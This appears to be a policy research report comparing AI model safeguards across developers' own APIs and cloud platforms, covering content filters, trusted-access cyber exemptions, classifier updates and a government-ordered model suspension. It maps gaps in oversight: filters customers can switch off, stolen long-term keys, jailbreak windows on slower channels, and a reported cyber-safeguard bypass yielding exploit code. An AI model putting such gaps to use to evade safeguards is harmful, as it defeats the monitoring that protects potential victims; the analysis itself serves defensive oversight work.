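xAI relies on more than training to make Grok safe. In its model card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI (2025) said it trains the model to refuse requests that would make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. On its own API, it also adds a fixed system prompt about safety and filters what users send. If Microsoft runs Grok on Foundry, as it does OpenAI's models, it would have to add the system prompt and the filters itself.

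xAI (2025) reported separate evaluations of Grok 4 for its API and its web app, but neither shows how Grok behaves on another company's cloud.

xAI's more recent safety assessments don't settle the question either. *xAI's Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework to assess whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Assessing these capabilities doesn't show which filters a cloud company runs. xAI has also released newer models since. By October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* was comparing Argon with Grok 4.7.

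According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, Microsoft adds its own text filter by default when customers use language models from its catalogue through a "serverless" deployment. The filter has the same four harm categories and medium-severity default as the one on OpenAI's models. Microsoft doesn't name Grok on the page, but the filter should apply if a customer deploys Grok this way.

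For general harms, this could make Grok safer on Foundry than on xAI's API. Suppose a user persuades Grok to write a joke that demeans a religious group. Microsoft rates demeaning language about such groups as medium severity, so its filter should block the joke. xAI's descriptions of its safeguards focus on weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse, so its own API might return the joke.

For questions about weapons, however, Grok could have weaker safeguards on Foundry than on xAI's own API. Microsoft's filter has no biology category and could miss a calmly worded question about growing a dangerous microbe. If Foundry also lacks xAI's safety prompt and input filters, the model's training would be the only safeguard against answering it.

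Customers can also easily turn off Microsoft's filter on catalogue models, either when they deploy a model or later, with a switch on the deployment's settings page, so the filter won't stop a customer who intends harm. They need Microsoft's approval to turn it off for OpenAI's models.

Microsoft applies the filter only when customers call the model through its Model Inference API. Customers who use a different API have to set up Azure AI Content Safety separately, and some may not notice that the filter is missing. These rules come from guidance for Foundry's "classic" portal, and the new portal may work differently. Two testers could therefore get different results from the same version of Grok on Foundry, so it helps to record the portal and API as well as the model.

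## Who can get reduced safeguards, and does approval carry across clouds?

OpenAI and Anthropic let vetted security professionals use models with weaker cyber safeguards, and both decide who qualifies even when the customer buys through a cloud. Their approval doesn't carry over to cloud platforms automatically. Customers approved by OpenAI must still ask AWS for access on Bedrock. Those approved by Anthropic must link each cloud account, and most Bedrock customers can't yet use the approval there. Vetting is much the same on every channel, but the controls after approval, such as sign-in rules and monitoring, differ.

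### Why a framework can permit weaker filters

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers need the kind of attack code that a cyber classifier blocks. Developers address this with trusted access, which gives vetted customers a model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed such exemptions from its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons if other controls "provide equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic suggested vetting users, securing their access, monitoring them, keeping logs and planning for incidents. In its safeguards report from that year, Anthropic said it vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its information.

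Anthropic considered whether an attacker could win an exemption by deception or steal an exempt customer's API key. It judged both unlikely because it monitored exempt customers and set security requirements for them. It also paid outside firms to watch for leaked keys, including on markets that sold keys from exempt organisations.

Exempt customers get weaker filters by design, so comparing their refusal rates with other customers' would reveal little about parity. For them, parity means equally strong vetting and replacement controls on every channel. A cloud company that runs the model also has to run some of those controls.

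Anthropic has since dropped the condition, which never covered cyber safeguards, but it is still a sensible standard for judging today's cyber schemes.

### OpenAI's Daybreak on Bedrock

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak Access, has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks, such as penetration tests, and adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both tiers for Bedrock on August 11. On Bedrock, Blue gives customers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards set for defensive work, and Red gives them GPT-5.6 Cyber.

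OpenAI vets the businesses that want reduced safeguards. According to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a business fills in a form and proves its identity through Persona, a verification company, before OpenAI decides whether it is eligible. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval. Bedrock customers go through the same steps. AWS's *Daybreak Red* tells them to enrol with OpenAI first and then request access through their AWS account team. AWS doesn't say whether it makes its own checks at that point.

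Approval for OpenAI's own API therefore completes the harder step but doesn't by itself give the customer access on Bedrock. OpenAI also ties each approval to particular organisations, projects and models, so a company that applied for the API should confirm that its approval covers Bedrock.

Bedrock offers a narrower choice of models, with only two Daybreak model names listed by OpenAI. On OpenAI's own API, Red customers can also get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and, with further approval, use GPT-6 Cyber. Astra would presumably refuse more of a Red customer's requests on Bedrock than on OpenAI's API.

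Customers also switch to the weaker safeguards differently on OpenAI's API and on Bedrock. On OpenAI's API, an administrator enables Daybreak for a project, and a setting in each request selects the tier. With older models, a request that omits the setting gets the highest tier available to the project, so a developer can use reduced safeguards without meaning to. OpenAI changed this default with GPT-6.1 Terra. On Bedrock, the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol has its own name, so a developer has to choose it deliberately. An administrator can presumably also use AWS's permission system to limit which employees may call it.

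Bedrock's monitoring looks weaker than OpenAI's. In its launch post, AWS said that Daybreak Red's lower refusal threshold comes with stronger identity verification, monitoring and access controls. But the monitoring it described is the same as for ordinary GPT models on Bedrock, where AWS keeps only flagged conversations and customers can ask it to keep nothing. On OpenAI's own API, projects with no data retention generally need "Private Safety Processing" before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, apparently so that OpenAI can still run safety checks. AWS mentions no such condition for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

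Sign-in rules may differ too. OpenAI requires single sign-on to use Red in an OpenAI organisation or workspace. By default, it also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. AWS's sample instructions for GPT-5.6 Cyber include a step for generating a long-term API key. AWS gives the same instructions for other models, so they are probably a template rather than a deliberate security policy, but customers tend to copy sample code.

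AWS's launch post lists both models as running in Northern Virginia, but its documentation for Daybreak Red lists only Ohio. The documentation is more likely to be right about Red, since it gives customers the Ohio address for their requests.

### Anthropic's classifier exemptions

Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, introduced in October 2026:

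| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

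All tiers forbid some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. They also leave Anthropic's biology safeguards in place, so a company that tests hospital networks can't use its approval to ask about pathogens.

Anthropic vets every applicant itself, whichever cloud they use, and reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Its evidence requirements are fairly demanding. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent client work. Anthropic said in October that it is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

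Approval can carry across clouds, but only after the customer links each cloud account to the Anthropic organisation that holds the approval. An administrator does this by running a command that proves control of the account. The company doesn't have to apply again to add another account, but the remaining steps depend on the channel:

| Channel | What an approved organisation must still do |
|---|---|
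| Claude API | Assign the tier to a workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS, or Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud | Link the account or project and turn on the tier |
| Microsoft Foundry | Deploy a Claude model, link the subscription and turn on the tier |
| Google-managed Claude | Link the project, turn on the tier, accept a safety addendum and share data with Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Have an exemption from data retention, link the account and turn on the tier |

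Availability differed more between clouds in July, when Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed the program as available on Foundry but not on Bedrock or Vertex AI. A tester who moved approved work from Anthropic's API to Bedrock would have faced stricter safeguards there, because the full classifiers would have applied again.

Anthropic still limits the program on Bedrock because, it says, Bedrock doesn't support human review of automated safety flags. This seems to contradict AWS, which says its staff may review conversations with Claude Fable. Both statements could be true if Anthropic is referring to Opus and Sonnet, which the program also covers but whose conversations AWS staff don't review. Anthropic may also want its own staff to do the review. Exempt customers on Google's service have to share their data with Anthropic, but AWS doesn't pass conversations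 to model developers.

Bedrock customers can join the program only if Anthropic has already excused them from data retention, so nobody keeps the conversations of those who get reduced classifiers. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* had barred organisations with zero retention from the program. Anthropic does select the customers it excuses, and it limits their use of the program to internal work. But log retention and later monitoring, two of the controls that its 2025 policy suggested as substitutes for a filter, are missing or much weaker. Exempt customers can also get reduced classifiers on channels other than Bedrock.

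Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where customers will store the record themselves, should restore some of that monitoring. Once it is available, Bedrock customers who use it will be able to apply for reduced cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's plans.

OpenAI also has trusted access for biology. In *Trusted access for biology research*, it asks applicants for a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. A laboratory that buys GPT models only through AWS or Microsoft might not have such an agreement, and would then have to deal with OpenAI directly.

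Microsoft's permission to switch off Azure's general content filter is a separate matter and doesn't admit anyone to a developer's trusted-access scheme.

### Who can use Claude Mythos?

Claude Mythos began as the version of Anthropic's strongest model for a few trusted organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access in April for an initial list of approved organisations, with priority for companies and open-source maintainers whose software much of the internet depends on. In June, AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without its safety classifiers.

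All three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program now include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so even an independent researcher with Defense Access can use them. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards by tier and warns that classifiers may still block some permitted work, so users can no longer assume that a Mythos model has no classifiers.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the access policies apply on every platform, and only approved partners can use Mythos on any of them. Customers approved through one channel must wait about five business days for access on a cloud. Those with a committed Anthropic contract must also complete a form and accept an offer in the cloud's marketplace.

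Foundry offers Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with limited availability. Anthropic tells customers to reach them with tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, rather than with an API key. These tokens typically expire after an hour. Bedrock's documented setup looks looser, because the sample instructions in AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* use a long-term key. The same document lists the model as available only in Northern Virginia.

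Anthropic's rules for organisations in its program are stricter than those instructions. Applicants must attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days. On Anthropic's API, customers with Red Team or Specialized Access must turn keys off entirely, as must those with Defense Access from December 15, 2026. If the attestation also covers keys issued by AWS, a customer who followed AWS's sample and left the key in place would violate it.

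It is also unclear who reviews Mythos 5 conversations on Bedrock. AWS's page for the model still requires customers to let AWS share their conversations with Anthropic. But according to another AWS page, AWS no longer shares conversations with model developers, and Mythos is not among the models whose conversations its own staff review. AWS may not have updated one of these pages. If both are accurate, AWS keeps the conversations but no person reviews them, although Mythos is the model for which human review matters most.

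### Do government regions have different filters?

AWS GovCloud is a pair of AWS regions for US government work and other sensitive workloads. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that these models had received two government security approvals there, FedRAMP High and Defense Department Impact Levels 4 and 5. Such approvals concern how a cloud protects government data, not whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack.

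AWS's guide to how Bedrock differs in GovCloud lists only which models are available and doesn't mention weaker filters. This is mild evidence that the safeguards are the same, since the guide would be a natural place to mention a change in abuse monitoring. But AWS might not publish a special arrangement with an agency.

GovCloud also appears to restrict access to prompts in the same way as AWS's commercial regions. AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* says that no operator from AWS, the customer or the model's developer can see prompts in GovCloud. AWS makes similar promises about Daybreak in its commercial regions.

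Agencies that need an exception generally have to ask the developer. AWS tells public-sector customers that some restrictions in developers' usage policies are absolute, while others have an approval or exception process. OpenAI has a separate Daybreak application for governments, and Anthropic accepts government red teams. An agency therefore doesn't get an exemption just by using GovCloud, AWS's regions for government work. GovCloud may be more restrictive, because AWS lists Daybreak Red only in Ohio and Mythos 5 only in Northern Virginia. An agency that had to keep its work inside GovCloud couldn't use either, even with the developer's approval.

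None of this necessarily applies to Azure Government, Microsoft's equivalent, because Microsoft runs its own content filter and abuse review and could set either differently for agencies.

### When one company approves and another enforces

Suppose OpenAI approves a security firm for Daybreak Red, and the firm uses GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock. A departing contractor copies the firm's long-term API key and uses the model to attack a hospital that never hired the firm. OpenAI knows what work it approved but can't see the requests. AWS may have kept some of them, but they look like the firm's normal work, and no AWS employee would ordinarily read them.

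OpenAI might miss this on its own API too, since it wouldn't necessarily know the firm's clients. But it could compare the requests with the firm's application and past use, and could itself suspend the account. On Bedrock, OpenAI and AWS have to pass warnings to each other, and AWS has to cut off access after OpenAI withdraws its approval. Neither company has published how long this takes. For comparison, OpenAI says changes to a project's Daybreak settings on its own API take up to about 15 minutes to apply, while Anthropic says only that changes to a linked Bedrock account "can take some time".

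The split also makes it harder to enforce limits on use. OpenAI forbids customers from passing Daybreak on to outsiders, and Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients. A breach would show up mainly in the traffic, which only AWS can check on Bedrock.

Vetting an organisation doesn't identify the individual user, even when one company handles the whole process. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

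However, cloud identity systems can be safer than an ordinary API key. A key works for anyone who holds it, and a long-term key works until it expires or someone cancels it. A thief who steals an Entra token has about an hour to use it, compared with up to a week for a key that the customer replaces weekly. Cloud customers can also give permissions to individual employees, log requests and keep traffic on private networks. Anthropic evidently sees value in this, since it tells Mythos customers on Foundry to use Entra.

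But the advantage comes from the type of credential, not from the cloud. Bedrock accepts long-term keys, while Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how customers of Anthropic's own API can sign in with short-lived tokens based on their AWS, Google Cloud or Entra identities. A bank that uses Entra could therefore get similar protection on either channel. Short-lived tokens also do little against an approved employee who misuses the model, or a thief who controls the employee's computer and can keep requesting new tokens. Catching those people depends on monitoring, which appears to be Bedrock's weakest area for Daybreak customers.

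## Is it the same model version, and do fixes arrive at the same time?

When the big clouds sell a model under the exact same identifier as the developer's own API, they probably run the same weights, but outsiders can't confirm this. Fixes don't always arrive at the same time. In 2025, Anthropic finished repairing a fault on its own API two days before it did so on Bedrock, and in August 2026 its own apps and API got an updated biology classifier before the clouds did. Switching a model off can be faster. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS announced the model's withdrawal from Bedrock the same evening.

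### What can differ under one model name

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so two channels that run the same weights in the same way should refuse the same requests, apart from randomness in the model's replies. But the same product name doesn't always mean the same weights. Developers often offer an alias, a name that they can point to a newer snapshot. Google, for example, tells Vertex AI customers that the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. *Silent Updates* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while it changed the model behind it in ten documented releases.

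A company that uses an alias on one channel and a fixed snapshot on another could see different refusals and wrongly blame the cloud platform. It can avoid this by requesting the same fixed snapshot on both. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each Anthropic model identifier has referred to one fixed snapshot, even though it no longer includes a date. If Anthropic followed this rule for Fable 5, the matching identifiers on its own API and Bedrock should refer to the same weights.

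Customers still have to take the operator's word for what an identifier refers to, because no developer in the survey offers a public way to check. Replicate, a smaller hosting company, comes closest to offering one. It labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents, so a tester can later confirm that the contents haven't changed.

A host can run the same snapshot at lower numerical precision. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed for the weights but rounds their values, which slightly changes the probability of each possible next word. Suppose that, for a borderline request, a model gives a 51% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 49% to one that begins an answer. Rounding could reverse the order, and a host that always picks the most likely word would then return an answer. Rounding could just as easily turn an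 answer into a refusal. If the model was almost certain to refuse, a small rounding error wouldn't change that.

Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Vertex AI identify the model version they serve but not its numerical precision, according to *Silent Updates*. Of the seven hosts in the survey, only Together AI discloses precision. Customers therefore can't rule out that the big clouds run models at lower precision than the developers do, though the lack of disclosure isn't evidence of it.

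Hardware and serving software can also affect a model's replies. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and has to optimise its software separately for each. It says it holds all three versions to strict equivalence standards.

Finally, the operator may add a system prompt that customers can't see, as xAI does on its own API. If a cloud company left that prompt out, the model might refuse less often even with identical weights. Outsiders would have to infer the difference from the model's behaviour.

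### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how the same model can behave differently across channels. It describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025 and gives separate figures for Bedrock and Vertex AI.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Some users were affected more often than these percentages suggest, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next one.

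The other two faults didn't affect third-party platforms. One was a wrong setting on the TPU servers for Anthropic's own API, which occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The other affected how Claude picks its next word. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely word when running on TPUs. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which word was most likely. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed the workaround in August 2025 because it thought it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a second bug, which sometimes produced completely wrong results.

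Anthropic wrote about the quality of answers and didn't report any change in refusals or classifiers. In principle, a fault that drops the most likely word could weaken a refusal, since a model's first few words often determine whether it declines or helps. Anthropic normally runs safety evaluations when it changes its systems, but it says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Refusals may therefore have been unaffected, or the tests may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change.

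The faults affected customers of Anthropic's own API most, so differences between channels don't always make the cloud worse. A repair can also take time to reach everyone. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but didn't finish installing the correction on its own platform and Vertex AI until September 16, and on Bedrock until September 18. It has since promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems customers use.

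### Older models that stay on sale

Cloud companies sometimes keep selling a model after its developer has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, from its own API on April 20, 2026, but *Silent Updates* found that AWS listed September 10 as its last day on Bedrock, 143 days later. The Canadian company Cohere retired the March 2024 version of its Command R model from its own API on September 15, 2025, while AWS listed August 19, 2026 as its last day on Bedrock, 338 days later. Both AWS dates were still in the future when the survey appeared in August 2026, so AWS may have changed them.

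Selling a model for longer doesn't in itself weaken its safeguards. The model keeps its trained refusals, and the operator can keep running the same classifiers. Claude 3 Haiku is also a poor choice for an attacker because it is much less capable than current models and predates Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic judged to need its strongest safeguards against weapons.

The danger would be a capable model whose safeguards nobody kept up to date. People keep finding jailbreaks after a developer freezes a snapshot. The developer can't improve that snapshot's refusals without changing its weights, so the model depends more and more on new versions of the classifiers.

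Suppose Anthropic retires Fable 5 from its own API and AWS sells it for another five months. If Fable 5 shares a text classifier with newer models, AWS can install each update for all of them at once. If its protection includes a probe, Anthropic would probably have to keep retraining that probe for a model it no longer sells itself. It would have some reason to, because its policy requires it to report on the safeguards of all publicly deployed models, which presumably include one sold only on Bedrock. But we can't tell from the retirement dates alone whether anyone is maintaining the safeguards.

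### How a classifier fix reaches a cloud

Anthropic can create a fix for a jailbreak in a few hours. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic describes asking language models to write many variations of a known attack, then training the classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another one to two hours. Deploying the new classifier can take days.

Anthropic tried this method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system. It trained the classifier on variations of the earlier half of the attacks and tested it on the later half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the rate of mistaken blocks on a set of difficult but legitimate biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A cloud company might therefore want to test an update before installing it, since its own customers would complain about mistaken blocks.

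Adjusting a classifier often takes between one and ten days in total, according to Anthropic, while a more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix. These estimates don't distinguish between channels. But installation, the step most likely to cause delay, is also the one that a different company may have to carry out:

| Model and channel | Who can spot an attack in the traffic | Who installs a new classifier |
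|---|---|---|
| Claude on Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google-managed Claude | Google | Presumably Google |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | Presumably AWS |
| GPT models on Azure | Microsoft | Presumably Microsoft |
| GPT models on Bedrock | AWS | Presumably AWS |
| Gemini on Google's API or Vertex AI | Google | Google |

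On Bedrock, Anthropic may also need AWS's help before it can start on a fix. AWS doesn't share the conversations with Anthropic, so if AWS spots a new attack on Fable 5, it has to describe the attack well enough for Anthropic to reproduce it.

An attacker can use a jailbreak until every channel has the fix. In a hypothetical case, a new highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak appears every 30 days, and Anthropic takes three days to block each one on its own API. Such a jailbreak would then work on that API one day in ten. If a cloud platform took three days longer, one would work there six days in 30, or one day in five, which is the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for such jailbreaks.

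Little public evidence shows how long the delay usually is. AWS says that new Claude features reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's own API, whereas Bedrock customers have to wait for AWS to integrate them. But safeguards don't necessarily follow that schedule, since Claude Platform on AWS also had to wait for the biology update in August. An urgent fix could arrive with less delay than a routine update like that one.

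### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 tested how quickly each channel could stop selling a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cyber safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities.

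The order arrived on June 12, three days after Fable 5's release. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the time as 5:21 p.m. Eastern, which it marks as unconfirmed, and lists Anthropic's own API, Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry among the suspended platforms. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). If both times are right, AWS posted the notice about four hours after the order, though it may have begun blocking requests earlier or later. GitHub also suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant, on June 12 (GitHub, 2026).

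AWS's wording is consistent with how work is divided on Bedrock, where Anthropic had to ask AWS to withdraw the model. On Foundry, Anthropic could presumably withdraw it without asking the platform.

The return is harder to date, but Bedrock may have resumed Fable 5 as early as Anthropic's own API, or even earlier. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic promised to restore the model on its own services the next day and on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes a reply from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on July 1, which was 11:50 p.m. on June 30 in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based.

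But the model's return to Bedrock was incomplete. The tester reached it through bedrock-runtime, one of Bedrock's two endpoints, using a route to servers in the United States. Requests to the other endpoint, bedrock-mantle, returned a message that the model didn't exist in all five regions tested, and a route for worldwide traffic also failed. This may explain why Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) described AWS that week as still working to bring Fable 5 back. In an undated post, Amazon says the model is available again on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS.

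GitHub announced on July 1 that Fable 5 was back in Copilot, in a post reproduced by TraeAI (2026). The release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) record Claude Sonnet 5's arrival on June 30 and Claude Opus 5's on July 24, but have no entry between June 29 and August 15 for Fable 5's return.

| Channel | Withdrawal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | June 12 | July 1 |
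| Amazon Bedrock | Notice posted on the evening of June 12, Eastern time | Partly working by 11:50 p.m. on June 30, Pacific time |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Presumably June 12 | Exact date unclear |
| Vertex AI | June 12 | Exact date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | June 12 | Exact date unclear |
| GitHub Copilot | June 12 | July 1 |

The dates are good evidence that the companies can quickly withdraw a model from every channel when a government orders it, but weaker evidence of what would happen if only Anthropic thought a jailbreak was serious. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* reported that Anthropic complied with this order but objected to it, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a widely used model. AWS might also act more slowly on a supplier's request if no government order backed it.

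Withdrawal is also technically easier than a fix, because the cloud company only has to block access to the model. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The cloud companies presumably had to install it before they brought Fable 5 back. The test on Bedrock doesn't show whether AWS had installed it, because the test consisted only of a greeting and a request for the model's name.

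While Fable 5 was offline, a delay in installing the classifier would have lost the companies sales without exposing anyone to the jailbreak. When a model stays on sale during an update, the slowest channel remains open to attack until it gets the fix. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic says it will start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A shared rating could help cloud companies decide which fixes to install first, but Anthropic's proposal doesn't set a deadline for installing them.

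## What has independent testing found, and how could parity be tested?

No published study appears to have sent the same harmful requests to a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) through both the developer's own API and a cloud platform and compared the refusals. Outsiders have compared companies' documents, measured how consistently a model answers on two channels, and built tests that detect when a host has altered a model. None of this work shows whether a biology or cyber classifier is as strong on Bedrock as on Anthropic's own API. A suitable test wouldn't need many prompts, since about 600 per channel would usually reveal a gap of three percentage points. The harder problems are the companies' terms of service and the way operators treat accounts that repeatedly trigger their safeguards.

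### What a scorecard of documents can show

In *Silent Updates*, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions, such as whether customers can request a fixed snapshot and whether the changelog covers changes to safety filters. They used four other questions to score seven hosts. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

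To connect a safety evaluation to a live API, an outsider must know which snapshot the developer evaluated and confirm that the API is running it with the same system prompt and classifiers. Only Anthropic met the first condition, and only partly. No developer met the second. OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't link that name to the dated snapshots in OpenAI's API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

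This is also a problem for comparisons with cloud platforms. A researcher who suspected that Bedrock's safeguards were weaker than the ones Anthropic had evaluated couldn't be sure that Anthropic's own API had the evaluated safeguards.

Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Vertex AI tied on the scorecard, with three points out of four each. However, Abraham and Bucknall listed Azure's default content filter as a difference from OpenAI's own API.

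One person assigned the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but didn't score the companies separately, so a second scorer might have reached somewhat different totals. The scorecard also measures only what developers disclose, so a developer could earn full marks with a classifier that amateurs can get around, or score badly with an excellent one.

### The closest comparison of two channels

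Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested seven closed models on two channels each. Three were Claude models on Anthropic's API and Bedrock, two were GPT models on OpenAI's API and Azure, and two were Gemini models on the Gemini API and Vertex AI. Each model did a harmless task, judging whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement. Suzuki sent each channel 70 prompts, five times a day for two days, and counted how often the answers to the same prompt differed.

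Suzuki detected a difference between channels only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Within a day, the model's full answer varied on 31 of the 70 prompts on Anthropic's API, but only 2 on Bedrock. Its verdict changed on 4 prompts on Anthropic's API and none on Bedrock, though a gap that small could be chance. Suzuki requested the same version with the same settings on both.

The likely cause is how each operator's servers run the model. Suzuki could make an open-weight model's answers vary or stop varying by changing one option in the serving software. That option controls whether other requests processed at the same time can affect a result. Haiku was also the only model in the test that ran without extra reasoning and at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word. The newer Claude and GPT models' answers varied on every prompt on both channels, which would have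 hidden a subtle difference between the channels.

Suzuki's results show that a closed model can behave differently on a major cloud platform even with the same name and settings. They aren't evidence about refusals, because the test documents were about glucose meters and contained nothing for a classifier to flag.

A related study, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), compared ChatGPT with OpenAI's API. The two often relied on different sources for the same question, even when they gave the same answer. OpenAI runs both, so this is another sign that services run by the same company don't always behave the same way.

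Customers sometimes report differences too. In a Microsoft forum post, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained that Azure refused harmless requests about booking medical appointments, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest ordinary setting. Another user replied that the refusals stopped when Mujtaba moved from Azure's East US 2 region to East US. That user suggested that a safety update might have reached one region first, or that the servers were overloaded, but gave no evidence for either.

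Nobody in the thread published the prompts or counted the refusals, so the complaint is only a lead. The refusals arrived as ordinary text rather than filter errors, which suggests they came from the model. A tester could check the complaint by sending the same prompts to both regions.

### How safety studies mix channels

Researchers who compare the safety of different models often access them through different channels. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, used Bedrock for Claude, OpenAI's API for GPT and the Gemini API for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 gave safe responses 86.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 85.5%. That half-point gap could come from the models, the channels or chance. Contreras counted refusals as safe, so an extra filter on one channel could have raised a model's score.

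*RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, also used Bedrock for Claude and OpenAI's API for GPT, but used Vertex AI for Gemini. Neither study was designed to compare channels, and the choice of channel may not have affected the results much. But readers can't use the scores as evidence about Claude on Anthropic's own API.

Mittal (2026) ran the whole study for *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* through Azure. Mittal asked four models to describe their rules for 45 kinds of harmful request, then checked whether they followed them. When Azure's filter blocked a prompt, Mittal counted this as a refusal by the model. For example, Mittal counted "How do I hunt down a human?" as refused by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, although the filter had blocked the prompt before o4-mini could answer.

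The model o4-mini followed its stated rules most consistently, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1. Both might score lower on OpenAI's own API, which doesn't have Azure's filter. Mittal marked the filtered prompts in the data, so researchers should be able to separate them. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that a block by Azure's content policy isn't direct evidence of what the model can do.

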